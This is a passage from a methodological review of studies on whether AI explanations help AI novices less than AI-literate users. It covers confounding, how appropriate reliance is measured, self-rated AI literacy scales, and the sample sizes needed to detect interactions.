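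These results do not contradict Buçinca and colleagues, who found their difference with forcing functions. Cau and Spano suggest that the results may also differ because the trait matters less when the task is complex. They asked whether the two groups differ when they engage with explanations. In the formula, with need for cognition in place of literacy, that difference is c + d, the head start plus the extra gain. It could be near zero because both terms are near zero or because one cancels the other.

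### Ten traits in 54 users

Researchers, including Pitts et al. (2026), continue to measure need for cognition, and some now test it alongside many other traits. In *Visual or Textual*, Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) did this with a tool that recommends videos to students. The tool explained each recommendation by showing how similar the video was to concepts the student had not understood. All 54 participants saw this information both as coloured charts and as text.

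The charts produced slightly more trust (5.64 against 5.28 out of 7) and satisfaction (4.21 against 4.01 out of 5). Ratings of control and transparency did not differ significantly. Ain and colleagues then tested whether the advantage of charts depended on need for cognition, five personality traits, two decision-making styles, familiarity with charts, or technical expertise, measured as self-rated knowledge of recommender systems.

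Need for cognition, familiarity with charts and technical expertise did not change the charts' effect on any of the four outcomes. More conscientious people gained more trust and satisfaction from the charts, more agreeable people gained more sense of control, and people who decide by intuition gained less trust. Four of the 40 tests (ten traits times four outcomes) were significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Ain and colleagues report that their findings remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but conclude that matching the format to a user's personality may not be necessary.

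This counts equally against AI literacy and need for cognition as moderators, so it does not favour the fourth view over the others. The evidence is also limited. The researchers chose 54 participants to detect a medium-sized difference between formats, and a difference between kinds of people is harder to detect. Everyone saw explanations in both formats, so the study cannot show whether some people benefit more than others from having an explanation. It also relied on ratings, which may not reflect performance. Ain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with text.

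The tool may also have required little knowledge of AI. The team had removed an explanation of how the system works because most users of an earlier version had found it too technical or unnecessary. Ain and colleagues suggest that the traits made no difference because the design was simple. People who think that explanations require prior knowledge would expect the same result, since the tool no longer included the explanation that required it.

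### What travels with AI literacy

Even a clear difference in how much explanations help novices and AI-literate users would not show that AI literacy caused it, because researchers don't assign literacy at random. The literate users are probably also younger, better educated and more comfortable with numbers, and any of these confounding factors could be the cause instead.

In an invented example, an explanation adds three points to the quiz scores of people who are good with numbers and one point to everyone else's. Knowledge of AI has no effect on the gain.

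| Invented example | Good with numbers (gain 3) | Not good with numbers (gain 1) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-literate users | 80% | 20% | 2.6 |
| AI novices | 20% | 80% | 1.4 |

The researcher finds that d is 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2 and concludes that explanations help novices less, which correctly describes the two groups. But teaching the novices about AI would not help them, because they lack numeracy.

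Two studies contain hints of this. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists had more medical expertise and also said they knew more about AI. Xuan and colleagues found that education predicted how well people interpreted explanations, while self-rated knowledge of machine learning did not.

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) studied several user traits together. They gave 149 people up to 20 minutes to check comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten words in each comment that most influenced its label. Participants then answered 12 questions about the system, worth 15 points in total.

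Older people understood less, scoring 0.065 points lower for each extra year of age, or 1.3 points over 20 years. People more open to new ideas also scored lower, which is harder to explain. Experience with AI had no detectable effect (p = .57), but almost everyone rated theirs between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the study could hardly test whether having a lot of experience matters. Everyone saw the explanations, so the scores do not show what the explanations added.

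In the same data, men reported more experience with AI than women did (r = .22), but age and experience were almost unrelated (r = −.07). Age was therefore a poor proxy for AI experience in this study, although it might be a better one in a sample that included both retired novices and young engineers. Because confounding varies from sample to sample, researchers have to check these correlations each time.

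A common remedy is to add the other trait to the regression. That is not enough for a question about moderation. If numeracy enters only as a separate term, the model allows numerate people to score higher but still assumes that they gain no more from the explanation than anyone else. The model also needs an interaction for numeracy:

outcome = a + b × explanation + c × literacy + d × (explanation × literacy) + e × numeracy + f × (explanation × numeracy)

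In the invented example, f would be 2 and d would fall to zero. The same applies to domain expertise and need for cognition. Nimmo et al. and Gaube et al. included several traits in their regressions, but no interactions between those traits and the explanation.

This method works only if the sample includes people with different combinations of these traits, such as engineers who know nothing about medicine and doctors who know a lot about AI. If everyone who knows AI is also good with numbers, regression can't separate the effects of the two. The method also works only for traits that researchers measured well.

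### A design that would separate the traits

A stronger design would assign the knowledge at random, as the researchers who trained people to read wiring diagrams did. Suppose people who know little about either accounts or AI are screening applicants for accounts jobs. The researchers measure everyone's need for cognition, education and numeracy, then randomly give a third of them a short course on how AI systems work, a third an equally long course on what accounts jobs require, and a third a course on something unrelated.

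Within each of these groups, half the participants then see the AI's recommendations alone and half see them with an explanation. Some recommendations must be wrong, and the researchers must know which ones. The outcome is appropriate reliance, measured separately for right and wrong recommendations.

The researchers can't teach need for cognition in an afternoon, but they could spread people high and low in it evenly across the three courses, and test whether those high in it gain more from the explanation after each course. They could also pay some participants, chosen at random, for every mistake they catch. If the payment helps people low in need for cognition use the explanation as well as everyone else, their problem was probably a lack of effort.

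If the fourth view is right, the explanation should help people catch more wrong recommendations after the accounts course than after the unrelated one, while the AI course should make little difference. The view is wrong, at least for this task, if the AI course makes as much difference as the accounts course.

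## What counts as a benefit

The four views rely on studies that measured different outcomes. Kalff and Simbeck collected ratings and quiz scores, Kühl and colleagues recorded how closely people followed an AI's guesses, and Spitzer and colleagues counted how many birds people identified correctly. An explanation can help novices more than AI-literate users on one outcome and less on another, so two views that seem to contradict each other may each be correct for the outcomes measured.

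### What ratings, quizzes and compliance can show

Perceived benefit is easy to measure, and it is sometimes the right outcome, since only users can say whether a panel seems clear or whether they would want it at work. But ratings cannot show that an explanation helped anyone understand or decide better. In Kalff and Simbeck's study, HR managers often felt better informed without answering more questions correctly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So if an explanation raises novices' ratings more than other people's, novices may have learned more or may just be easier to reassure.

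Objective understanding is a better test, because a quiz can identify people who only feel informed. But someone can know how a system reached a result without knowing whether the result is right. A recruiter might correctly answer that the software gives experience the most weight, but not know whether M. Muster would be good at the job. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* about their own explanations, which described how an AI system had judged the price of a used car but added no evidence about the car. They also cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which showing people how a model worked could make them less likely to notice its large errors, because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

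Compliance records what people do, and researchers can measure it without knowing the right answers. When each decision is a yes or a no, the calculation is simple:

compliance = decisions that match the AI's recommendation ÷ all decisions

As with Kühl and colleagues' age guesses, this shows whether an explanation persuades people, but not whether they were right to be persuaded.

### Appropriate reliance as two rates

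According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), explanations have often failed to produce appropriate reliance, and many studies have found that they can reduce it. Measuring it takes two rates:

- acceptance of correct advice = correct recommendations accepted ÷ all correct recommendations
- rejection of wrong advice = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice accepts 100% of the good advice and rejects 0% of the bad, while someone who flips a coin each time gets about 50% on both. Either way the two rates add up to about 100%, so a total well above 100% is a rough sign that a person's decisions separate good advice from bad.

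That person may not have needed the advice, though. A recruiter who already wanted to invite an applicant will be counted as accepting a recommendation to do so even if she never looks at it. Many researchers therefore ask people to decide alone first, and use stricter versions of the two rates, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

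An explanation can lead people to accept more of the AI's correct answers but also to give up more of their own. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to the AI's correct answers more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations. But they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. The size of both differences is very uncertain, and plausible values range from about 1 point to more than 20.

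Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only when they know the right answer, and in hiring nobody may ever learn how a rejected applicant would have done. There is also little evidence about experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. Researchers have therefore rarely compared novices with anyone else on the outcome that best reflects the quality of decisions.

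### When more compliance means worse decisions

Suppose novice recruiters have to decide whether to invite each of 100 borderline applicants. The AI makes a recommendation for each one, but the cases are hard and only 40 of its recommendations are right. The numbers are invented.

| Novice recruiters (invented) | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
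| Wrong recommendations rejected | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Compliance | 48 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Right decisions | 60 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

The explanation makes novices agree with the AI more often, whether or not the AI is right. Their compliance rises by 20 points and their accuracy falls by 4.

If AI-literate recruiters start with the same scores and ignore the explanation, their scores don't change. The literate users' gain minus the novices' gain, d, is then 0 − 20 = −20 for compliance and 0 − (−4) = +4 for accuracy. A researcher who measures compliance might report that novices gain more, while one who measures accuracy might report from the same data that explanations help novices less.

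The result for accuracy also depends on how good the AI is:

accuracy = share of advice that is correct × acceptance of correct advice + share that is wrong × rejection of wrong advice

If the AI were right about 80 of the 100 applicants and the rates stayed the same, the novices' accuracy would rise from 60% to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, and d on accuracy would be −12. The recruiters and the explanation are the same in both cases, so the result of a study that reports only accuracy may mostly reflect which AI the study's designers chose.

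Mishra and colleagues found a milder version of this. In their experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 40% to 38%, which could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, mainly because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Mishra and colleagues warn that the same shift could lower accuracy if the AI were less reliable than its users. They adjusted for participants' familiarity with AI but did not test whether it changed the effect of explanations, so the experiment does not show whether novices responded differently.

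### Trust and reliance among 432 students

Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, measured appropriate reliance, AI literacy and need for cognition. They recruited 432 undergraduates from computing-related courses at the University of Florida. Each student worked out what 14 short pieces of Python code would print, and a chatbot gave a recommendation with its reasoning for each one. The advice was correct for eight problems and deliberately misleading for six.

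The students accepted about 98% of the correct recommendations and 86% of the misleading ones. Pitts and colleagues' main score, the share of the 14 recommendations that a student handled correctly, averaged 61.8%. A student who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, because 8 of the 14 were correct.

Students who trusted the chatbot more had lower scores (r = −.42). Self-rated AI literacy (r = .03) and need for cognition (r = .04) had almost no correlation with the score, but the link between trust and reliance varied with both traits. Each standard deviation of extra trust went with a score 3.6 points lower among students one standard deviation below average in AI literacy, and 5.7 points lower among students one standard deviation above average.

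It would be easy to conclude that AI literacy makes trust more dangerous. The reported coefficients suggest something less dramatic when they are used to compare students with the same level of trust:

| Score difference for one standard deviation more of the trait | Low trust | Average trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | +1.9 points | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Need for cognition | +1.5 points | +0.5 | −0.5 |

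Here "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average. More literate students did slightly better, but only if they distrusted the chatbot. Pitts and colleagues suggest that even reflective or knowledgeable students may stop checking once they trust a system.

Another possible reason is that high-trust students had little room to differ. Their predicted score is about 57%, which is what anyone gets by accepting everything, whatever they know about AI. The advantage at low trust is also only about a quarter of one problem out of 14. Pitts and colleagues tested four traits, and after a standard correction for multiple tests, neither the result for AI literacy (p = .014) nor that for need for cognition (p = .040) would be significant.

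The direction of cause is also uncertain, because students rated their trust after the task. Trust may have stopped them from checking the chatbot's work, or catching its mistakes may have lowered their trust.

Even a much stronger result would not settle whether explanations help novices less, because every student received the chatbot's reasoning and there are no scores without it for comparison. Pitts and colleagues also tested the interaction between trust and literacy, while d measures the interaction between explanation and literacy.

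### False trust in a language model's answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a group that saw no explanations. They gave high-school graduates eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with a language model's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

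There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of four additions: the model's full reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 46% | 47% |
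| Reasoning trace | 75% | 46% | 42% |
| Summary of trace | 66% | 49% | 44% |
| Argument for | 74% | 42% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 41% |

False trust is the share of wrong answers among those a person believed. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

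Their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The reasoning trace increased belief in correct answers by 15 points and left belief in wrong ones unchanged, which is an improvement. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, by 4 points. Each percentage in the first two columns comes from about 100 judgements, so differences smaller than about 14 points could easily be chance, including the apparent advantage of two-sided arguments in rejecting wrong answers.

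The experiment is more convincing as evidence that ratings are a weak measure of benefit. People said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the reasoning trace. Yet a different model wrote the argument afterwards, while the trace came from the run that produced the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they believed 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

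Palod and colleagues asked people how often they used AI tools but did not measure how much they knew about AI. They grouped their results by whether people said they could solve each problem. On problems people said they could not solve, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and between 51% and 59% with an explanation. On problems they said they could solve at once, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and no higher with any explanation. This fits the idea that people gain most when they know least, but the knowledge they lacked was of maths and science, not AI.

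### Correct decisions that users abandoned

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined whether explanations lead people to abandon correct decisions, the most obvious way explanations could do harm. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. People decided alone, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their minds. About half also saw a SHAP explanation of feature importance. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it wrong half the time.

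A "positive consultation" means switching from a wrong decision to the AI's correct one, and a "negative consultation" means switching from a correct decision to the AI's wrong one. Participants averaged 0.6 positive and 1.0 negative consultations, so the advice left them slightly worse off. These averages include participants who saw no explanation.

To find out what explanations contributed, Matschak and colleagues fitted a model of how people's perceptions related to their switches. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Perceived transparency then had opposite associations with negative switches, in standard deviations:

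- directly: −0.26
- through greater trust in the AI's competence: +0.21
- through giving the AI more responsibility for the outcome: +0.22

Together these come to +0.17, so people who found the AI more transparent abandoned more correct decisions overall. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage and undermine scrutiny at the same time.

The evidence that explanations themselves caused the harm is weaker. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly with negative switches (r = .105), which could be chance in a sample of 200 (p ≈ .14). The researchers assigned explanations but could not assign trust or feelings of responsibility, both of which they measured after the task. One responsibility statement was that the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation", and people who had just followed the AI several times would have good reason to agree with it.

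Matschak and colleagues measured knowledge of AI with one self-rated question. They used the answers as a control variable and did not test whether explanations affected novices differently.

### Which outcome matters to whom

A person affected by a decision, such as a rejected job applicant, usually has no recommendation to accept or overrule. She needs an accurate understanding of why she was rejected, whether the reason is a mistake she can challenge, and what would change the result. A good study would test her understanding of those points and check whether her next step makes sense. Her satisfaction matters too, but it is a risky target because an employer could satisfy applicants with a soothing explanation that discourages justified complaints.

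For a professional who makes the decision, appropriate reliance matters most, and researchers should report both rates because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A recruiter who wrongly follows advice to invite someone loses an hour on an interview, but if she wrongly follows advice to reject someone, the applicant may lose a job and nobody may notice. Compliance is a reasonable substitute only where the AI is known to be much more accurate than the people using it.

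An auditor has to judge the whole system, so the best test is whether an explanation helps her find faults that researchers planted, without raising too many false alarms. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study felt confident about their charts but missed most of the planted problems, so an auditor's own rating of an explanation is weak evidence that it helped her.

These purposes also affect how much d matters. A company can choose auditors who know AI, so an explanation that only experts can use may be good enough for auditing. Since it can't choose applicants that way, the relevant figure for them is b, what the explanation adds for novices, even if experts would gain more.

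## How AI literacy is measured and whether the groups were shown to differ

To compare novices with people who know AI, researchers first have to decide who counts as AI-literate, and most let participants rate themselves. They then have to test whether the explanation helped one group more than the other. Several studies report such a difference without running this test.

### Asking people to rate themselves

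By June 2024 researchers had published at least 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, nearly all of them since 2021. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found that 13 of the 16 rely on self-ratings and the other three are tests with right and wrong answers.

SNAIL, which Kalff and Simbeck shortened for their HR managers, is a typical self-rating scale. One of its statements is that the person can "describe the concept of explainable AI". The managers rated themselves 2.88 out of 5 on this statement, on average, but were not asked to describe the concept.

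MAILS is longer, with 34 statements rated on an 11-point scale. Eighteen cover using, understanding and recognising AI and knowing the ethical issues. The rest cover creating AI and psychological skills, such as resisting persuasion by AI and managing one's emotions when using it. Researchers can use the 18 literacy statements alone. If they use all 34, a calm person may score higher than an anxious one who knows just as much.

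Lintner considers AILS, a 12-statement scale, the best supported for use with the general public. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives some of its statements, including "I can distinguish between smart devices and non-smart devices" and "I always comply with ethical principles when using AI applications or products". A recruiter could truthfully agree with both without knowing how to read a feature-importance chart.

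Some experiments measure AI literacy with only one or two questions. Kühl and colleagues' age-guessing experiment used two, and someone who used a chatbot every day but rated their AI skills at 1 out of 5 counted as highly literate.

### How good the scales are

Most of the scales are internally consistent, meaning that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. This consistency is only weak evidence that a scale measures literacy, because general self-confidence would produce the same pattern. The HR managers' answers were very consistent, and those who rated themselves highly in one area of SNAIL usually did so in the other two. AI literacy may be one broad ability, or some managers may agree with any statement about what they can do.

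Lintner found much less evidence on other points. Few research teams had checked whether the people a scale is meant for find its statements relevant and understandable, and none of the four SNAIL studies he reviewed had done so. No team had estimated a scale's measurement error. SNAIL also has a floor effect. For 14 of its 31 statements, more than 15% of the original sample gave the lowest possible answer. This makes it hard to tell complete novices from people who know a little, which is a drawback in research about novices.

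*Meta AI literacy scale*, which presents a short version of MAILS, warns that the heavy use of self-ratings raises questions about quality, and that researchers cannot test hypotheses with an unreliable or invalid measure.

### Tests with right and wrong answers

The AI literacy test, which its developers tried out on 1,286 university students, has 30 multiple-choice questions and one sorting task. The students scored 18.8 on average, while guessing on the multiple-choice questions would earn about 7.5. The topics range from where people meet AI in daily life to the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning. An invented question on the harder topic might be:

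*A shop's software sorts customers into groups that nobody defined in advance. What kind of learning is this?*

The answer is unsupervised learning, because nobody gave the software examples of correct groups. Someone who doesn't know this gets no credit for being confident.

Tests have weaknesses too. Lintner expects some questions about typical uses of AI to go out of date. The only test he found for the general public, SAIL4ALL, has 56 true-or-false statements in four parts, and researchers cannot combine the parts into one score. The statements about what AI can do fit together poorly, and there are signs that many people score near the maximum.

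A good AI literacy score may also have little to do with understanding explanations. Knowing what unsupervised learning is would not help a recruiter notice that the "Important features" panel doesn't show whether expected salary helped or hurt an applicant. Researchers could ask about the panel directly, but then they would be measuring how well people understand the explanation, which is supposed to be the outcome. A reasonable compromise is to test knowledge that helps people read explanations in general, such as that a model's inputs need not be causes in the real world.

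Lintner recommends giving the same people a test and a self-rating scale to see how well the results agree. Kalff and Simbeck had no test scores to compare with their managers' ratings. Ehsan and colleagues avoided the problem by using a short test to select both groups.

### How a poor measure changes d

Suppose an explanation really does add two more points to literate users' quiz scores than to novices'. A researcher sorts people by self-rating. In the group that looks literate, 70% really are and 30% are overconfident. In the group that looks like novices, 10% are literate but modest. The researcher will then find, on average:

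observed d = 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2

Inaccurate self-ratings tend to hide part of a real difference, assuming that confidence itself doesn't affect the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for a quiz but less so for perceived benefit. People who rate themselves generously may also rate a new panel generously, so a study could find a positive d for perceived benefit even if knowledge of AI made no difference.

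Researchers lose information when they cut a literacy scale into groups. If scores follow a bell curve, splitting participants at the median loses about as much information as discarding a third of them. It also puts someone just above the median in the same group as an expert. A regression that uses the full scale avoids both problems, although it usually assumes that each step up in literacy changes the explanation's effect by the same amount.

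### Significant in one group but not in the other

If an explanation has a significant effect among AI-literate users but not among novices, that does not show that it helps literate users more. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) explains why. Researchers often test the effect separately in each group and draw that conclusion from such a result.

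In one of their examples, an estimate of 25 has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10, and another estimate of 10 has the same standard error. The 25 is significantly above zero and the 10 is not. To find out whether the two differ from each other, a researcher has to test the difference, which has its own, larger standard error:

(25 − 10) ÷ √(10² + 10²) = 15 ÷ 14.1 ≈ 1.06, or p ≈ .29

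There is no good evidence that the groups' gains differ. A separate test for novices can show only whether their gain is distinguishable from zero. A non-significant result may be compatible with no gain or with a gain as large as everyone else's.

This problem also affects results that are not borderline. Gelman (2019), in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares a p-value of .005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with one of .2, which most would dismiss. The corresponding estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error, which could easily be chance.

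Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls the mistake very common and suggests that it helps explain why so many small studies seem to find interactions. Another reason it gives is that researchers whose main result fails may split the sample in different ways until something is significant.

Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, provide a clear case involving AI literacy. They told 196 people about rejected loan applications and said that either a person or an automated system had made the decision. Everyone received the same kinds of explanation. The researchers then split the participants at the median of self-rated AI literacy and compared the two deciders within each half:

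| p-value for automated system against human | Low AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Informational fairness | .312 | .021 |
| Trustworthiness | .995 | .042 |

Informational fairness is the degree to which people feel they received enough information about a decision and how it was made. AI-literate participants rated the automated system significantly higher on both measures, while the other participants showed no significant preference. Schoeffer and colleagues concluded that AI literacy has a moderating effect.

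The two halves were about the same size, so it is possible to compare them roughly from the p-values. For informational fairness, .021 and .312 correspond to about 2.31 and 1.01 standard errors. If both preferences went in the same direction, the test is:

(2.31 − 1.01) ÷ √2 ≈ 0.92, or p ≈ .36

For trustworthiness, the same calculation gives p ≈ .15. AI literacy may still have mattered, but these results don't show that it did. The experiment also could not show whether explanations help AI-literate people more, because every participant received one.

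Kühl and colleagues made the same inference from separate tests when they compared a chart with an overlay in each literacy group.

### Why moderation takes so many people

Testing the difference directly is the right approach, but it needs far more participants than most of these studies had. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains where the 16 comes from.

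Suppose N people take part, half of them novices and half AI-literate, and half of each group sees an explanation. If σ is the standard deviation of scores within each group, then:

- The average effect of the explanation compares two groups of N/2 people. Its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.
- The interaction, d, compares four groups of N/4 people. Its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

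So d is twice as uncertain as the average effect, and it is often smaller. If it is half the size, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect d as reliably as the average effect.

The multiple depends on how different the groups are. This table uses Gelman's numbers, with novices and literate users in place of his two unnamed groups:

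| Novices' gain | Literate users' gain | Average gain | d | People needed, compared with testing the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same number |

A study needs about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation, and about 2,000 for the same chance of detecting an interaction half that size.

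Other sources give similar figures. According to Data Colada, if a study of 100 people finds an effect, a study designed to show that the effect is 70% smaller for another group needs 800 people. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* covers medical trials that test two treatments at once. For an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, it lists a required sample of 664 people to detect an interaction of 0.6 and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

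*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* classifies interactions by shape, and the competing views here predict different shapes. If an explanation helps beginners and harms experts, as in the research on wiring diagrams, a small experiment can detect the difference. If novices gain nothing and AI-literate users gain a lot, the study can be a reasonable size. But if novices gain only somewhat less, which seems the most likely version of the claim that explanations require prior knowledge, hardly any of the experiments on AI explanations are large enough to show it.

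Small studies also exaggerate the interactions they find. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Gelman calculates that when such a study does detect the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance.

This calls for caution about the opposite results that Truss and colleagues found for two kinds of AI experience. For perceived understanding, the interaction with use of XAI tools was a little under half the size of the average gain. The multiple of 16 does not apply exactly, because each participant rated the charts both with and without the added text, which is more efficient than comparing separate groups. Still, the true interaction is probably closer to zero than the reported one.

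### Testing the HR managers against each other

On perceived benefit, the contrast that Kalff and Simbeck report between literacy groups could come from group sizes alone. Suppose a panel raised ratings by 0.3 points both for the 30 or so managers of low AI literacy who saw it and for the 62 or so of medium literacy, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 1 point:

- Low literacy: 0.3 ÷ (1 ÷ √30) ≈ 1.64, or p ≈ .10
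- Medium literacy: 0.3 ÷ (1 ÷ √62) ≈ 2.36, or p ≈ .02

The same gain is significant only in the larger group. The reported p-values for important features, .09 and .0055, look much like this.

A change and its p-value also give a rough standard error, which can be used to test the differences the paper leaves out. For important features, ratings rose by about 0.1 points more in the high-literacy group than in the low-literacy group. The standard error of that difference is about 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly thirty times as many managers to reliably detect a difference that small.

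The ranking criteria panel may be an exception. If novices' ratings of it barely changed, the difference between their change and the medium group's larger rise would be just significant, at around p = .04. But this is only one of several such comparisons, so it is weak evidence. The data are therefore too weak to support the conclusion that people need some knowledge of AI before they feel any benefit.

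The quiz scores give a different answer:

| Change in correct answers | Low AI literacy | High AI literacy | Difference (d) | Rough p for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | −0.22 | +1.37 | 1.59 | < .001 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.57 | +0.26 | 0.83 | .01 |
| Ranking criteria | −0.56 | −0.44 | 0.12 | .7 |

These p-values are approximate because the original tests compared ranks rather than averages. But the difference for important features is more than four times its standard error, so a proper test would very probably confirm it. AI literacy seems to have made no difference for ranking criteria.

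A small sample was enough to show a difference because the two groups moved in opposite directions with important features. The low and medium groups did not clearly differ on that panel (0.42 points, p ≈ .2). Managers in the top third of the scale had nearly all of the advantage, so a straight-line model of literacy would describe these results badly.

### Whether the difference survives the odd starting score

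The high group's starting score with important features was unusually low. Correcting for this reduces their gain to 0.96 points and d from 1.59 to 1.18. Regression to the mean can therefore explain about a quarter of the difference, but the rest is still about three standard errors from zero.

A fairer correction gives each literacy group one starting score, regardless of which panel its members saw later. Averaging the three reported scores gives about 2.79 for the low group and 2.25 for the high group. With these starting scores, d is 1.41 for important features, 0.73 for counterfactuals and 0.41 for ranking criteria.

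The fixed order of the screens is also a problem. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effects of practice or boredom only if they are equal in both groups. If novices tire sooner, or if confident managers rush through the first screen and take more care with the second, d would be positive even if the explanation did not help. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the high group started poorly on the plain dashboard with all three panels.

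One comparison avoids both the starting scores and the order, because it uses only the second screen:

| Correct answers on the second screen | Low AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| With important features | 2.48 | 3.35 |
| With ranking criteria | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| Advantage of important features | 0.31 | 1.31 |

Managers who saw important features outscored those who saw ranking criteria by a full point more in the high-literacy group than in the low-literacy group. The paper does not report the standard deviation of the quiz scores, but if it was 1.2, slightly more than pure guessing would produce, this difference has a p-value of about .01. The high-literacy managers who saw important features are unlikely to have been better at quizzes by chance, because they had the lowest scores on the first screen.

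The result for counterfactuals is much weaker on this comparison. They beat ranking criteria by 0.51 points in the high group and 0.19 in the low group. That 0.32-point difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the 0.83 in the earlier table comes from the gap on the plain dashboard, where novices were ahead.

The second-screen comparison is also limited, because it compares one panel with another rather than with no explanation. It shows that highly literate managers gain more from having the better panel. To measure how much each group gains from having any panel, Kalff and Simbeck would have needed to show some managers the plain dashboard twice.

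The experiment provides evidence that AI literacy affects how much explanations help, but only for one panel and one outcome. The managers rated their own literacy, so the high-literacy group may have benefited because they were more confident or more used to software, rather than because they knew how AI works.

### Literacy can predict ratings without moderating anything

A large later study, *There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022), shows another way to mistake a result for moderation. It asked 397 people to judge a lender that had rejected someone's application, and randomly gave each person one of four amounts of information. The first group learned only that the lender had rejected the application. The second also learned that an automated system had made the decision and which factors it had considered. The third also learned the order of the factors'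 importance, and the fourth also saw three counterfactuals, such as that the applicant would have received the loan if the property had been in a rural area.

| Average rating out of 5 | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| With factors | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| With factors and their importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| With factors, importance and counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

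More information made people feel better informed, and people with higher AI literacy also felt better informed. Fairness ratings were 0.59 points higher for each extra point on the literacy scale and 0.37 points higher for each extra level of information. These two figures are hard to compare directly because people differed little in literacy, so a whole point was an unusually large gap. Measured in standard deviations, the link was stronger for information (0.47) than for literacy (0.31).

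People with higher AI literacy also trusted the system more, but apparently only because they felt better informed. Once the model included informational fairness, literacy had almost no remaining link to trust (−0.02).

None of this is moderation. In the formula, the 0.59 is a head start: it shows that literate people gave higher ratings on average over all four amounts of information. The model had no interaction between information and literacy, so it could not show whether literate people gained more from the extra information. These two invented patterns both have an average gap of 0.6 points:

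| Literate people's rating minus novices' (invented) | No moderation | Strong moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection only | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| With factors | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| With factors and their importance | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| With factors, importance and counterfactuals | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The distinction matters because one of the study's arguments implies moderation. Schoeffer and colleagues expected AI-literate people to give higher ratings partly because they may "extract" more from explanations. People who saw only the rejection had almost nothing to extract. If the argument is right, the gap between more and less literate people should be small in that condition and grow as the lender gives more information. If the gap were just as large with no explanation, it would need another cause.

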